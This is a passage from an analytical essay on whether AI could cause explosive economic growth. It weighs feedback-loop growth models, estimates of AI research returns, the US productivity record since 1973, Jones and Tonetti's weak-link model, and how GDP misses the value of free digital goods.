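A doubling every 900 years is growth of about 0.08 percent a year. Someone in 1700 with perfect statistics would have seen growth slightly above this, and faster than in antiquity. That would have been some evidence that growth was rising, but not that it would soon be dozens of times faster. When plague cut the world's population in the fourteenth century, an economist could have concluded that the fastest growth was in the past.

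Vinding's comparison across doublings would not have led to that mistake, because the losses of the fourteenth century lasted much less than one doubling. The decline since 1960 has lasted for more doublings than any before it.

If Hanson is right about the jumps, slow growth today is weak evidence against another one, just as slow growth in 1700 was weak evidence against the arrival of steam power. But he is generalising from only two jumps, which give weak grounds for expecting a third. Although Vinding thinks Hanson overlooks the recent slowdown, he accepts that it doesn't decisively undermine the case for a new growth mode.

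### When machines do the research

In Tom Davidson's 2021 report, machines take the place that people used to have in the feedback loop. As *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises it, more ideas lead to more AI systems, which lead to more ideas. Whether this loop produces explosive growth depends on how much each round adds to the next.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth, according to Tadepalli, because any essential task left to people would otherwise hold the rest back. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu ask what happens once AI can substitute for human labour. FAI reports their condition in terms of α, the exponent on the inputs that people can accumulate by investing, such as machines, buildings and AI systems. If those inputs double, output rises by a factor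 of 2^α directly. Research effort doubles too, and with a return of 0.32 this eventually raises technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or 1.25. Growth accelerates if the two effects together more than double output, which requires:

α + 0.32 > 1, or α > 0.68

Today α, capital's share of income, is about a third, so doubling the capital stock multiplies output by 1.26. Even if research effort doubled as well, multiplying output by a further 1.25, the total rise would be only 57 percent. Each round of investment therefore yields less output than the next round needs. If machines could do nearly all work and α rose to 0.9, doubling both would multiply output by 1.87 × 1.25 = 2.3, and each round would yield more than the next one needs.

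The condition also helps explain past growth. In the farming example above, population grew with output and only land was fixed, so α was 0.75 and growth could accelerate. Once higher incomes no longer led families to have more children, labour stopped growing with output and α fell to capital's share. On this model, growth should be slow in a world with excellent software and human workers, which agrees with the threshold version.

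FAI objects that the return of 0.32 should fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, just as each additional guest worker in Qatar is worth less because there are already so many. It also argues that increasing returns in one industry need not carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it grows, but eventually people want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza don't necessarily help with those. It adds that people remain the final consumers and have only 24 hours a day in which to consume.

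The comparison with guest workers is weaker than it looks, because an extra worker adds little when buildings and equipment don't increase along with the workforce, and in Erdil and Besiroglu's model they do. Land would remain fixed, and perhaps energy and minerals too, so the argument returns to Vinding's physical bottlenecks. FAI's doubt about the 0.32 is harder to answer, because the estimate comes from an economy in which people did the research and effort grew by around 5 percent a year. Nobody has observed what happens when it grows by 100 percent. FAI expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but not to a sustained 30 percent a year.

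A 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek generalises the condition to several feedback loops at once. Cunningham and his colleagues explain how it applies to AI. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, which helps them find still better algorithms and earn money that buys more chips and data for training and research. In the version Cunningham and his colleagues derive, growth accelerates if the strengths of these loops add up to more than one. For example, loops with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would be enough together, although none could sustain an acceleration alone.

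### How strong is the feedback now?

Most current estimates leave out money and chips and cover only whether software could sustain an acceleration by itself. If AI systems do the research, doubling their efficiency doubles research effort, so the return to research has to exceed one for progress to accelerate. In the table, the estimates for chips and the US economy follow from Bloom's figures, and Tadepalli calculated or collected the others.

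| Technology | Doublings of technology per doubling of research effort | Range |
|---|---|---|
| US economy (TFP) | 0.32 | |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 to 1.26 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Transistors per chip | About 5 | |

The central estimates for software cluster around one, the dividing line between acceleration and fading growth. Tadepalli gets his own figure by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 by research staff growth of 0.86, both in logarithmic units per year. He adds a second condition, that AI systems take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough, and finds that recent progress probably meets it. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations that draw each input from its range of uncertainty. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion,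 because the inputs come from noisy and mostly historical data. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty.

Cunningham and his colleagues instead ask how much AI is already helping. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks. Their figures show algorithmic efficiency and research effort each roughly tripling every year, which implies a return of one. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent.

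They then compare this threshold with experience at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when any benefit to engineers was still uncertain. Engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold of 15 percent. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach it. Cunningham and his colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and conclude that the feedback does not yet sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

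The conclusion is sensitive to how fast efficiency grows. Cunningham and his colleagues assume that it triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold. If everything else stayed the same, tenfold growth would raise the return to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, which is less than the 9 percent they calculate. However, they could also be underestimating the growth in research effort, which would lower the return and make the threshold harder to reach. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold.

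Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI might not raise GDP growth. Cunningham and his colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI systems could rapidly get better at improving AI while remaining mediocre at work where results are hard to check.

### Were the hardware trends really slowing?

Vinding bases much of his case for scepticism on hardware. Besides the slowdowns in Moore's law and supercomputers, he pointed out that the computing power used to train the largest AI systems had grown more slowly after 2018. He told one of his critics that they probably disagreed mainly about hardware, since he saw no reason to expect explosive growth there.

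The claim about training was true relative to an unusually fast period. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year, which could not last long. But since 2010, according to figures Cunningham and his colleagues cite, training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, doubling about every five or six months. Growth slowed but was still many times faster than Moore's law. Data on training runs since 2024 are scarce, so it isn't clear whether that pace has continued.

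Better figures exist for the total supply of AI chips, whose combined computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. At the traditional pace of Moore's law, chips would improve by about 41 percent a year, so most of this growth must come from making more chips and designing them specifically for AI. The reader who debated Vinding had expected something like this, imagining an explosion in the number of chips and the efficiency of software that would matter even if individual chips hardly improved. Vinding thought rapid growth in the number of chips was even less likely without large gains in efficiency, but the figures for AI chips so far count against his view.

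Such growth in computing would be enough for a growth explosion under very generous assumptions. With a return of 0.32, research effort must grow about 2.3-fold a year for TFP to grow 30 percent a year, and AI computing capacity is growing faster than that. But computing capacity counts as research effort only if AI systems can do all of the research, including any physical experiments. The return of 0.32 would also have to hold far outside the range in which Bloom and his colleagues estimated it.

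The current growth in capacity would also have to last. If chips improved at the pace of Moore's law, spending on them would still have to rise about 2.3-fold a year to sustain that growth. Spending that began at 1 percent of world output would equal all of it in under six years, unless output had begun to grow explosively by then. Cunningham and his colleagues list this among the best arguments against an acceleration, along with limits on power and local opposition. In the first three months of 2026, opponents forced the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

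## Computers and US productivity from 1973 to 2019

The United States adopted computers early and heavily, and its productivity growth fell as it did, making it the closest precedent for the pattern Vinding describes. Labour productivity is a better measure than GDP because GDP also depends on how many hours people work. The table shows approximate labour productivity growth rates for American businesses outside farming, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series.

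| Period | Growth of output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1947–73 | 2.8 |
| 1973–95 | 1.5 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.0 |
| 2005–19 | 1.4 |

US productivity growth roughly halved after 1973, as the first microprocessors were coming into use, and stayed low for two decades. It then ran at double that rate for nine years before falling back. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, put the average since 1889 at about 2.25 percent a year, so growth in both slow periods was well below the long-run rate.

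### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American companies had by then spent billions of dollars on information technology (IT), but analysts could not show that computers had contributed much to productivity, according to *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (Oliner and Sichel, 1994).

Computer technology was improving very quickly. According to economist Dale Jorgenson's *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, in Issues in Science and Technology, memory chips of a given performance became roughly 40 percent cheaper every year from 1974 to 1996, and the price of logic chips, which do the calculating, fell by about half every year from 1985 to 1996. Nearly all of this progress happened while productivity growth was slow.

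Oliner and Sichel concluded that nobody should have expected computers to raise growth much, because they were still such a small part of the economy's equipment.

### Why a fast-growing input adds so little

In growth accounting, an input's contribution to growth is its own growth rate multiplied by its share of income. According to Byrne and colleagues, computer hardware earned about 1 percent of American business income from 1974 to 1995, software another 1 percent and communication equipment 1.3 percent. If the hardware available per hour of work grew by 25 percent a year, it added about 0.25 percentage points to productivity growth. At the same growth rate, hardware would have had to earn 20 percent of all income to add 5 points.

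Economists use the income share as the weight because a firm buys computers until the last one only just pays for itself. A bank that buys one computer for a million dollars to process its customers' accounts will also buy computers for typing memos once the price falls to a thousand dollars. The added computing power does less valuable work, so computing can grow many times over while output rises only slightly.

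The income share is known to be too small a weight if one firm's computers also benefit other firms, or if a firm must spend heavily on retraining and reorganisation that the accounts leave out.

According to growth accounting, computers added little to US growth before 1995 mainly because the economy had few of them relative to its other equipment. This limits what the slow years imply for Vinding's argument, because they don't show whether each further improvement in computers was adding less than the one before.

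### The boom and its end

The contribution of computers then rose sharply. Productivity grew 1.04 percentage points a year faster in 1996–99 than in 1991–95. The San Francisco Fed reproduces Oliner and Sichel's breakdown of the increase, in which the parts do not quite add up because of rounding:

| Source of the increase | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Greater use of IT | 0.45 |
| More efficient production of IT | 0.37 |
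| More efficient production of everything else | 0.30 |
| Other | −0.10 |

IT accounts for 0.82 points, nearly four fifths of the total. The second row covers gains within the industries that make IT. If a chip factory produces twice as many chips with the same staff and equipment, national productivity rises even if the buyers don't use the chips in any new way.

Jorgenson reached a similar result for total output in *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*. He finds that capital's larger contribution after 1995 raised growth by close to a percentage point, and that IT investment accounted for more than half of that increase.

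The boom ended around 2004. Byrne and colleagues find that the use and production of IT added 0.64 percentage points to annual productivity growth from then until 2012. This was far less than during the boom and slightly less than between 1974 and 1995, even though computers had improved enormously. IT still accounted for more than a third of productivity growth, because everything else contributed so little.

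These years are better evidence for diminishing returns than the years Solow was talking about, because computers were no longer a small input. Hardware, software and communication equipment accounted for 6.4 percent of business income, up from 3.3 percent before 1995. Since that share had almost doubled while the contribution from using IT had fallen slightly, IT per hour of work must have been growing only about half as fast as before.

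Part of the decline was unrelated to how useful computers were. Manufacturers moved much of their production abroad, and the share of American business output that came from computer hardware, communication equipment and semiconductors fell by more than 70 percent from its peak in 2000. An American firm that bought an imported server gained as much from it as before, but the efficiency gains in making it now appeared in another country's statistics. Byrne and his colleagues also suspected that official price indexes had missed much of the recent fall in chip prices.

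"Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?" (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) concluded that it was not. Its baseline forecast was productivity growth of about 1.8 percent a year, with 2.5 percent possible if faster progress in IT encouraged innovation elsewhere. Actual growth up to 2019 was below the baseline.

### Electric motors took decades too

The economic historian Paul David gave another answer to Solow in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He compared computers with electric motors, which had also spread for decades before they did much for productivity.

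In a steam-powered factory, belts drove the machines from a central shaft. Many owners who switched to electricity kept this arrangement and used a large electric motor to turn the shaft, which saved little. Owners gained more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order the work required, put up lighter buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant redesigning the factory, and few owners would do that while the old one still worked.

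The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the US until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Computers also spread slowly. The microprocessor appeared in 1971, but manufacturers sold only about 20 million personal computers in 1990.

The economist Charles Jones makes the same comparison in a talk that the blog survival8 (2026) summarises. Firms needed spreadsheets, word processors and databases before computers were much use to them, and they also had to reorganise their work.

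Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who find that productivity grew by less than 1.5 percent a year for 25 years after the arrival of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine. Growth was then twice as fast for a decade from 1915. The computer era followed a similar pattern, with about 25 slow years and then a decade of faster growth from 1995.

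David published his comparison five years before the boom began, so he didn't choose it to fit the boom. But two technologies are a small sample, and the length of the delay depends on the starting date. If we count from the first power station, the delay until 1915 is 33 years rather than 25.

Syverson also points out that productivity growth during electrification slowed after its first surge and later picked up again, which gives some hope of a second boom from computers. No second surge had arrived by 2019, and the evidence since 2020 has to be considered separately because of the pandemic and the AI boom.

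### What slow growth would have predicted in 1990

Someone who applied Vinding's reasoning in 1990 would have noticed that computers had improved enormously since 1973 while productivity growth had halved. They might have predicted that growth would stay at 1.5 percent or fall further, and that better computers would add less and less.

The second prediction would have failed within ten years, by which time computers were adding much more to growth than before and total growth had doubled. The forecast of 1.5 percent would have been more accurate over a longer period. Based on the rates in the table above, productivity grew by an average of about 1.9 percent a year from 1990 to 2019, so output per hour in 2019 was about 12 percent higher than if it had grown steadily at 1.5 percent.

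At any point in this period, a prediction that growth would not explode would have been right. Even at the height of the boom, productivity grew only slightly faster than it had between 1947 and 1973. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses this kind of record as a baseline. It argues that because no earlier technology pushed growth past 3 percent, we should expect something very different from AI only if we have strong evidence.

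The boom therefore shows that slow growth today is poor evidence about how much a technology will add to growth in ten years. But the boom also faded, which counts against the gradual version of the explosion hypothesis. If growth rises steadily as machines take over more tasks, the boom should have been an early stage of that rise. Instead, growth fell back to the rate of the 1970s and 1980s, even though machines were doing far more than in those decades.

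The threshold version, which claims that nothing dramatic happens until the last tasks are automated, is compatible with both the boom and its end. So far it has been only a verbal claim, but economists have a model in which this can happen. The model also explains why computers have done so little to raise growth.

### Weak links

A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but American income per person has still grown at close to 2 percent a year, about its average since 1870. The Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summarises Charles Jones's explanation that production depends on its weak links. For example, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because rubber seals failed in the cold, and better engines or computers would not have saved it.

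Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a growth model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. According to the summary of their result in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), AI could in principle replace people in producing ideas and make growth explode, but the parts of the economy that are hard to improve limit growth.

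Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend the model and fit it to American data. Their economy produces output by combining a fixed set of tasks. If every task matters equally, the production function is:

Y = Z × [average over all tasks of Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and Z covers any productivity gains that affect all tasks equally. People or machines can do each task:

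Yᵢ = (output per machine × machines) + (output per worker × workers)

Workers and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, so a firm automates the task once machines improve enough to be cheaper. Substitution between tasks is harder, so a hospital still needs nurses even if its record-keeping is free.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use about 5 percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite.

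The elasticity also determines what happens to spending. If σ is 0.5 and the price of an automated task relative to other tasks falls to a quarter of its old level, firms double their relative use of it, and their relative spending on it halves. As machines improve, spending therefore shifts to the tasks people still do, and the rapidly improving part of the economy gets less and less weight in growth accounting unless machines keep taking over new tasks.

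Jones and Tonetti think computers show this effect. The share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 percent, while computing power grew enormously.

In figures from Byrne and his colleagues, the income share of hardware and communication equipment fell from 3.2 to 2.7 percent after 2004, but software's share rose from 2.8 to 3.8 percent, so the total for IT increased slightly. The fall in computers' income share is therefore good evidence about hardware but much weaker evidence about computing as a whole.

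There are better reasons to think σ is below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model, σ must be lower than this elasticity because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. They use 0.3 for σ.

### One model, slow growth and a late explosion

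A simple case shows how much depends on the last tasks. Suppose that σ is 0.5, that all tasks start out equal, and that automation makes a task completely free. Suppose also that nobody moves from one task to another. With this elasticity the production function simplifies to:

1/Y = average over all tasks of 1/Yᵢ

The same formula gives the average speed of a journey made up of equal stretches of road. If a car could cover half the stretches instantly, the journey would take half as long, however fast that half went. Tasks that machines do for free likewise drop out of the average, and only those left to people count. If β is the share of tasks that machines do, output is multiplied by:

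1/(1 − β)

The table compares this with the result when σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use.

| Share of tasks automated | Output multiplied by, σ = 0.5 | Output multiplied by, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 1.3 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 2.7 |
| 99 percent | 100 | 7.2 |

With σ at 0.5, automating half of all tasks doubles output. If that takes 50 years, it adds about 1.4 percent a year to growth, which is an ordinary rate even though machines have become infinitely good at half of everything people do. Someone looking only at growth might therefore underestimate how much machine intelligence had improved.

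But automating the next tasks raises output much more. Raising the automated share from 50 to 90 percent multiplies output by five, and raising it from 90 to 99 percent multiplies output by another ten. If machines take over 1 percent of all tasks every year, output grows by 1 percent in the first year, 2 percent in the 50th, 10 percent in the 90th and 33 percent in the 97th. Growth therefore doesn't cross Davidson's 30 percent threshold until the 97th year, when only 3 percent of tasks are left to automate.

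Over the first 50 years, growth rises by only 1 percentage point, and ageing or weaker gains from schooling could easily hide that increase. The slowdown since 1973 is therefore weak evidence against an explosion of this kind.

The example assumes that workers stay at their old tasks, which understates the gain from automation. If they moved to the tasks that machines couldn't do, automating half the tasks would leave twice as many workers for each remaining task, and output would quadruple instead of doubling. The example also assumes that automated tasks cost nothing, which overstates the gain because machines have to be built and powered.

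Jones and Tonetti apply the general version of the formula to software, which accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy. If every task that software now performs became free, output would rise by about 2 percent with σ at 0.5 and by less than 1 percent with σ at 0.3. They also calculate that making a third of the economy free, roughly the part that pays for people's cognitive work, would raise output by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.2, the same reasoning gives the result that the Conversable Economist quotes from Jones, that automating half of all inputs raises GDP by only 19 percent.

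In these calculations, β must be a share of costs, because the half of its tasks that a firm automates may account for only a tenth of its costs. The calculations give the one-off gain from making a fixed set of tasks free. A forecast also requires knowing how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks.

### How fast have machines taken over tasks?

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. They got these figures by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over.

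By these estimates, machines took over about 0.9 percent of all tasks each year before 1975 and 0.4 percent a year after 2000. But as a share of the tasks left to people, the rate stayed near 1.7 percent a year.

In the example above, if machines take over 1 percent of all tasks each year, growth accelerates and eventually explodes. If they instead take over 1.7 percent of the *remaining* tasks each year, output grows by about 1.7 percent a year indefinitely, because some tasks always remain. The historical pattern looks much more like the second case, which fits both the ordinary growth of the past and a future without an explosion.

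The estimates are sensitive to the automation rate, which Jones and Tonetti obtained using ChatGPT. In an earlier draft, they called this use of ChatGPT the weak link in their results. From the automation rate, they infer that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If ChatGPT's rate is twice the true one, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

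Using the original estimates, Jones and Tonetti calculate that total factor productivity (TFP) growth up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower if firms had never automated any task that people still did in 1950. Machines could have improved just as quickly at the tasks they already did, but the tasks left to people would have held back growth. So computers could have been very important to growth even if it didn't speed up, because it might have slowed sharply without them.

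### Jones and Tonetti's projections

To simulate future growth, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines lead to more automation in both production and research. In one of their two main simulations, machines keep improving at the pace typical of private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

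| | Pace of private business | Pace of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent in 2075 | About 6 percent in 2030 and nearly 10 percent in 2040 |

In the slower simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the faster one, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The faster simulation starts with growth at about twice the actual rate, so it is best read as a thought experiment.

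As in other feedback models, growth explodes only if the loop from output through ideas and automation back to output has a strength above one. Jones and Tonetti get 0.95 for the slower simulation and 2.06 for the faster one. At 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, but it would still be only 2.5 percent in 2075. At 0.90, it would settle at 9 percent. Because small errors in the loop's strength change the long-run result so much, the slower simulation is hardly a prediction that growth will stay ordinary forever.

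Jones and Tonetti's estimates have also changed between versions. In their main simulation, output was 19 percent above trend by 2060 in the January 2026 version and 13 percent above trend in the March version. Slides from a talk Jones gave in May show growth of 13 percent in a scenario where Moore's law applies to everything. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to the model, dates that figure to 2040. The general finding that growth speeds up but takes decades to do so has not changed.

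Slow growth today does little to distinguish between the long-run outcomes in the two simulations. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task and falls towards 0.5 percent if 3 percent of tasks always need people, but the two paths are almost identical for the next 75 years.

### How slow could the last tasks be?

Sceptics can accept the whole model and still doubt that an explosion is near. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep doing some tasks for decades, such as calming an elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

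Experience supports some of this caution. Jones points out that more than 20 years have passed since driverless cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in 2005. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would soon read scans better. But reading scans was only part of radiologists' work, and there are now more of them than in 2016, earning more.

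If a few tasks can never be automated, automation can raise output a great deal, but only up to a limit. With σ at 0.3 and 5 percent of tasks left to people, infinitely productive machines would multiply output by about 3.6. After that, growth would depend on how quickly people got better at their tasks.

Critics reply that the model assumes too much continuity with the past. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the economist Dominic Coey (2026) mainly objects that new ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits would be greatest. He adds that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and that it treats AI as ordinary capital even though some systems are starting to resemble digital workers.

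The point about incentives is sound, but the incentive isn't new. Teaching, nursing and building work have accounted for a large share of spending for decades, and anyone who automated them could have become very rich. If the automation estimates are roughly right, firms have still automated only about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Coey's objection holds only if AI makes automating these tasks easier as well as more profitable.

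Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general-purpose work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He thinks AI changed the historical trend about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show the effect. Their series stop between 2017 and 2023, so they can't rule this out.

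His evidence is weaker for physical work. He relies largely on the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI systems can complete, and assumes the same trend applies to robots. But rewiring a building requires hands, sensors and reliable hardware as well as planning. He does accept that other weak links, such as energy, would still limit growth once robots could do people's work.

A long tail of difficult tasks need not prevent an explosion. Bazzichi and colleagues report that growth can explode despite bottlenecks in the 2026 model by Davidson and his co-authors, provided that automation advances fast enough. In the simple example with σ at 0.5 and nobody moving, all growth comes from the shrinking human share of tasks. For growth of 30 percent a year, machines would have to take over about 23 percent of the remaining tasks annually. That is nearly 14 times the estimated past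 rate of 1.7 percent, and the remaining tasks are the ones that have so far been hardest to automate.

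## Free digital goods and what GDP leaves out

Weak links could explain why output grew slowly while computers improved so much. Some economists have suggested a simpler explanation, that output grew faster than the statistics show because so much of what computers provide is free. If so, some or all of the slowdown Vinding points to never happened.

### Why a free service adds so little to GDP

Because a web search has no price, statisticians don't count it as household consumption, even if it saves the user a trip to the library. The search company earns its money from advertisers, who treat the payments as a business cost. A shoe company's spending on advertisements, for example, enters GDP only through the price of its shoes.

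Most chatbot use is free too. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) report in *Making AI Count* that OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service as of May 2025, and an estimated 400 million weekly users. So only about one user in 26 was adding directly to measured consumption.

Consumer surplus is what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Suppose three drivers would pay up to $30, $20 and $12 for a road map that costs $10. Their $30 of spending counts towards GDP, but their $32 of surplus doesn't. If a free app then replaces the map and the drivers spend their $30 on other goods, GDP stays the same, even though they now have the app as well as the other goods.

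GDP does capture the results of free services that people use at work, because customers pay for those results. If a free chatbot lets an accountant serve twice as many clients, the extra fees count as output. Coyle and Poquiz point out that statistics from the Industrial Revolution would not have revealed the new factory system, though they would have shown more steam engines and more cotton. The reply that GDP leaves out free goods is therefore strongest for leisure and household life, and much weaker for an explosion in which machines run laboratories and factories.

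### Paying people to give up Facebook

Economists can find out what a free good is worth by asking how much people would need to be paid to give it up. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers did this in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019). The blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) describes their Facebook experiment. Each participant chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month for a payment. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of 12 payments between $1 and $1,000, with at least 200 people per amount.

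The researchers made the choice binding for one in every 200 participants. They monitored their online status for 30 days and paid only those who had stayed off Facebook. This gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

The median Facebook user would have accepted about $48 to give up the service for a month in 2016, and about $38 in 2017. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also asked about whole categories of service, and the median values for 2017 were far higher, at about $17,500 a year for search engines, $8,400 for email and $3,600 for digital maps. These answers are less reliable because the choices were hypothetical. The search figure also measures the loss of every search engine at once, which would make many people's jobs much harder.

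Brynjolfsson, Collis, Eggers and two co-authors have since used such valuations to build GDP-B, which adds the benefits of new and free goods to ordinary GDP. They estimate that including Facebook would have raised American growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year. American productivity growth fell by about 1.5 points after 2004, so it would take between 14 and 30 new goods as valuable as Facebook to offset the fall.

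Other candidates include messaging services, digital maps and smartphone cameras. To value the cameras, the researchers asked students in the Netherlands for the lowest payment they would accept to have theirs sealed for a month. Students who named less than a randomly drawn price could be among the one in 50 whose cameras the researchers sealed with signed tape that broke if peeled off.

Such valuations are hard to add up, however. Someone who gives up Facebook can still use Instagram, so adding their separate values understates what people would lose if both disappeared. There is also an upward bias. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* objects that GDP-B includes the surplus from a few successful new goods but leaves out goods that people have come to value less. A full account would subtract the surplus people lost when Facebook replaced whatever they did before.

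Users of generative AI surveyed by Collis and Brynjolfsson wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month. With 82 million American users, that implies a consumer surplus of about $97 billion a year, or 0.33 percent of American GDP in 2024. If nearly all of this surplus appeared in the two years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, counting it would add about 0.17 percentage points to growth in each of those years. The surplus is probably larger now that more people use these tools. But to add one percentage point to a single year's growth, it would have to increase by about $293 billion in that year, three times the entire estimated surplus.

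### A constant error cannot cause a slowdown

Even large unmeasured gains don't explain a decline in growth unless those gains have increased. The table shows this with American labour productivity growth, in percent a year.

| | 1995–2004 | 2005–15 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured growth | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| True growth if statisticians miss 0.5 points in both periods | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
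| True growth if they miss 0.5 points at first and 2.0 later | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |

If GDP understates growth by half a percentage point in both periods, true growth is higher in each but slows by just as much. The slowdown disappears only if the error quadruples to two points in the later period.

The gradual version of the explosion hypothesis requires an even larger increase in unmeasured growth, because it predicts that growth rises. If statisticians missed half a point of world growth a year in the 1960s, true growth was higher in the 2010s only if they missed more than 2.6 points a year in that decade.

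Earlier errors were not negligible. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf note in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016) that video recorders and mobile phones entered the American consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had already fallen by around 80 percent. In the 1990s a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the index missed quality improvements in new goods worth at least 0.5 percent a year.

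*Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019), by Philippe Aghion and four co-authors, identifies another large error. When a product disappears, statisticians often assume that its price would have risen as fast as the prices of surviving products. But products often disappear because something better replaced them. If a new restaurant serves better food at the same price as the one it drove out of business, customers have gained, but the price index doesn't record the gain. The paper estimates that official US statistics missed about half a percentage point of growth a year this way from 1983 to 2013, mostly in hotels and restaurants. The error didn't increase much after 2005, so it doesn't explain the slowdown either.

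### Syverson's four tests

The economist Chad Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, finds that if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, American GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, which is 15 percent of GDP, or $8,400 per person. To explain the whole slowdown, the unmeasured value of free and improved goods would have to have grown by that much between 2004 and 2015.

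Syverson's first test compares countries. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 countries with suitable data (all but Spain), and the average rate fell from 2.58 to 1.38 percent a year. If unmeasured digital goods were responsible, growth should have slowed more where people used these goods more. But he found almost no relationship between the size of the slowdown and the share of households with broadband, and no clear relationship with the share of the economy devoted to producing information and communication technology.

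The broadband comparison covers only 25 countries, so it can't rule out a modest effect. Within its margin of error, a country where the share of households with broadband was 20 percentage points higher could have slowed by about 0.3 points more. That is still small next to the average slowdown of 1.2 points.

Syverson then collected estimates of the consumer surplus from the internet and scaled them up to 2015. Four studies that inferred the surplus from households' demand for broadband imply between $17 billion and $132 billion a year, less than 5 percent of the missing output.

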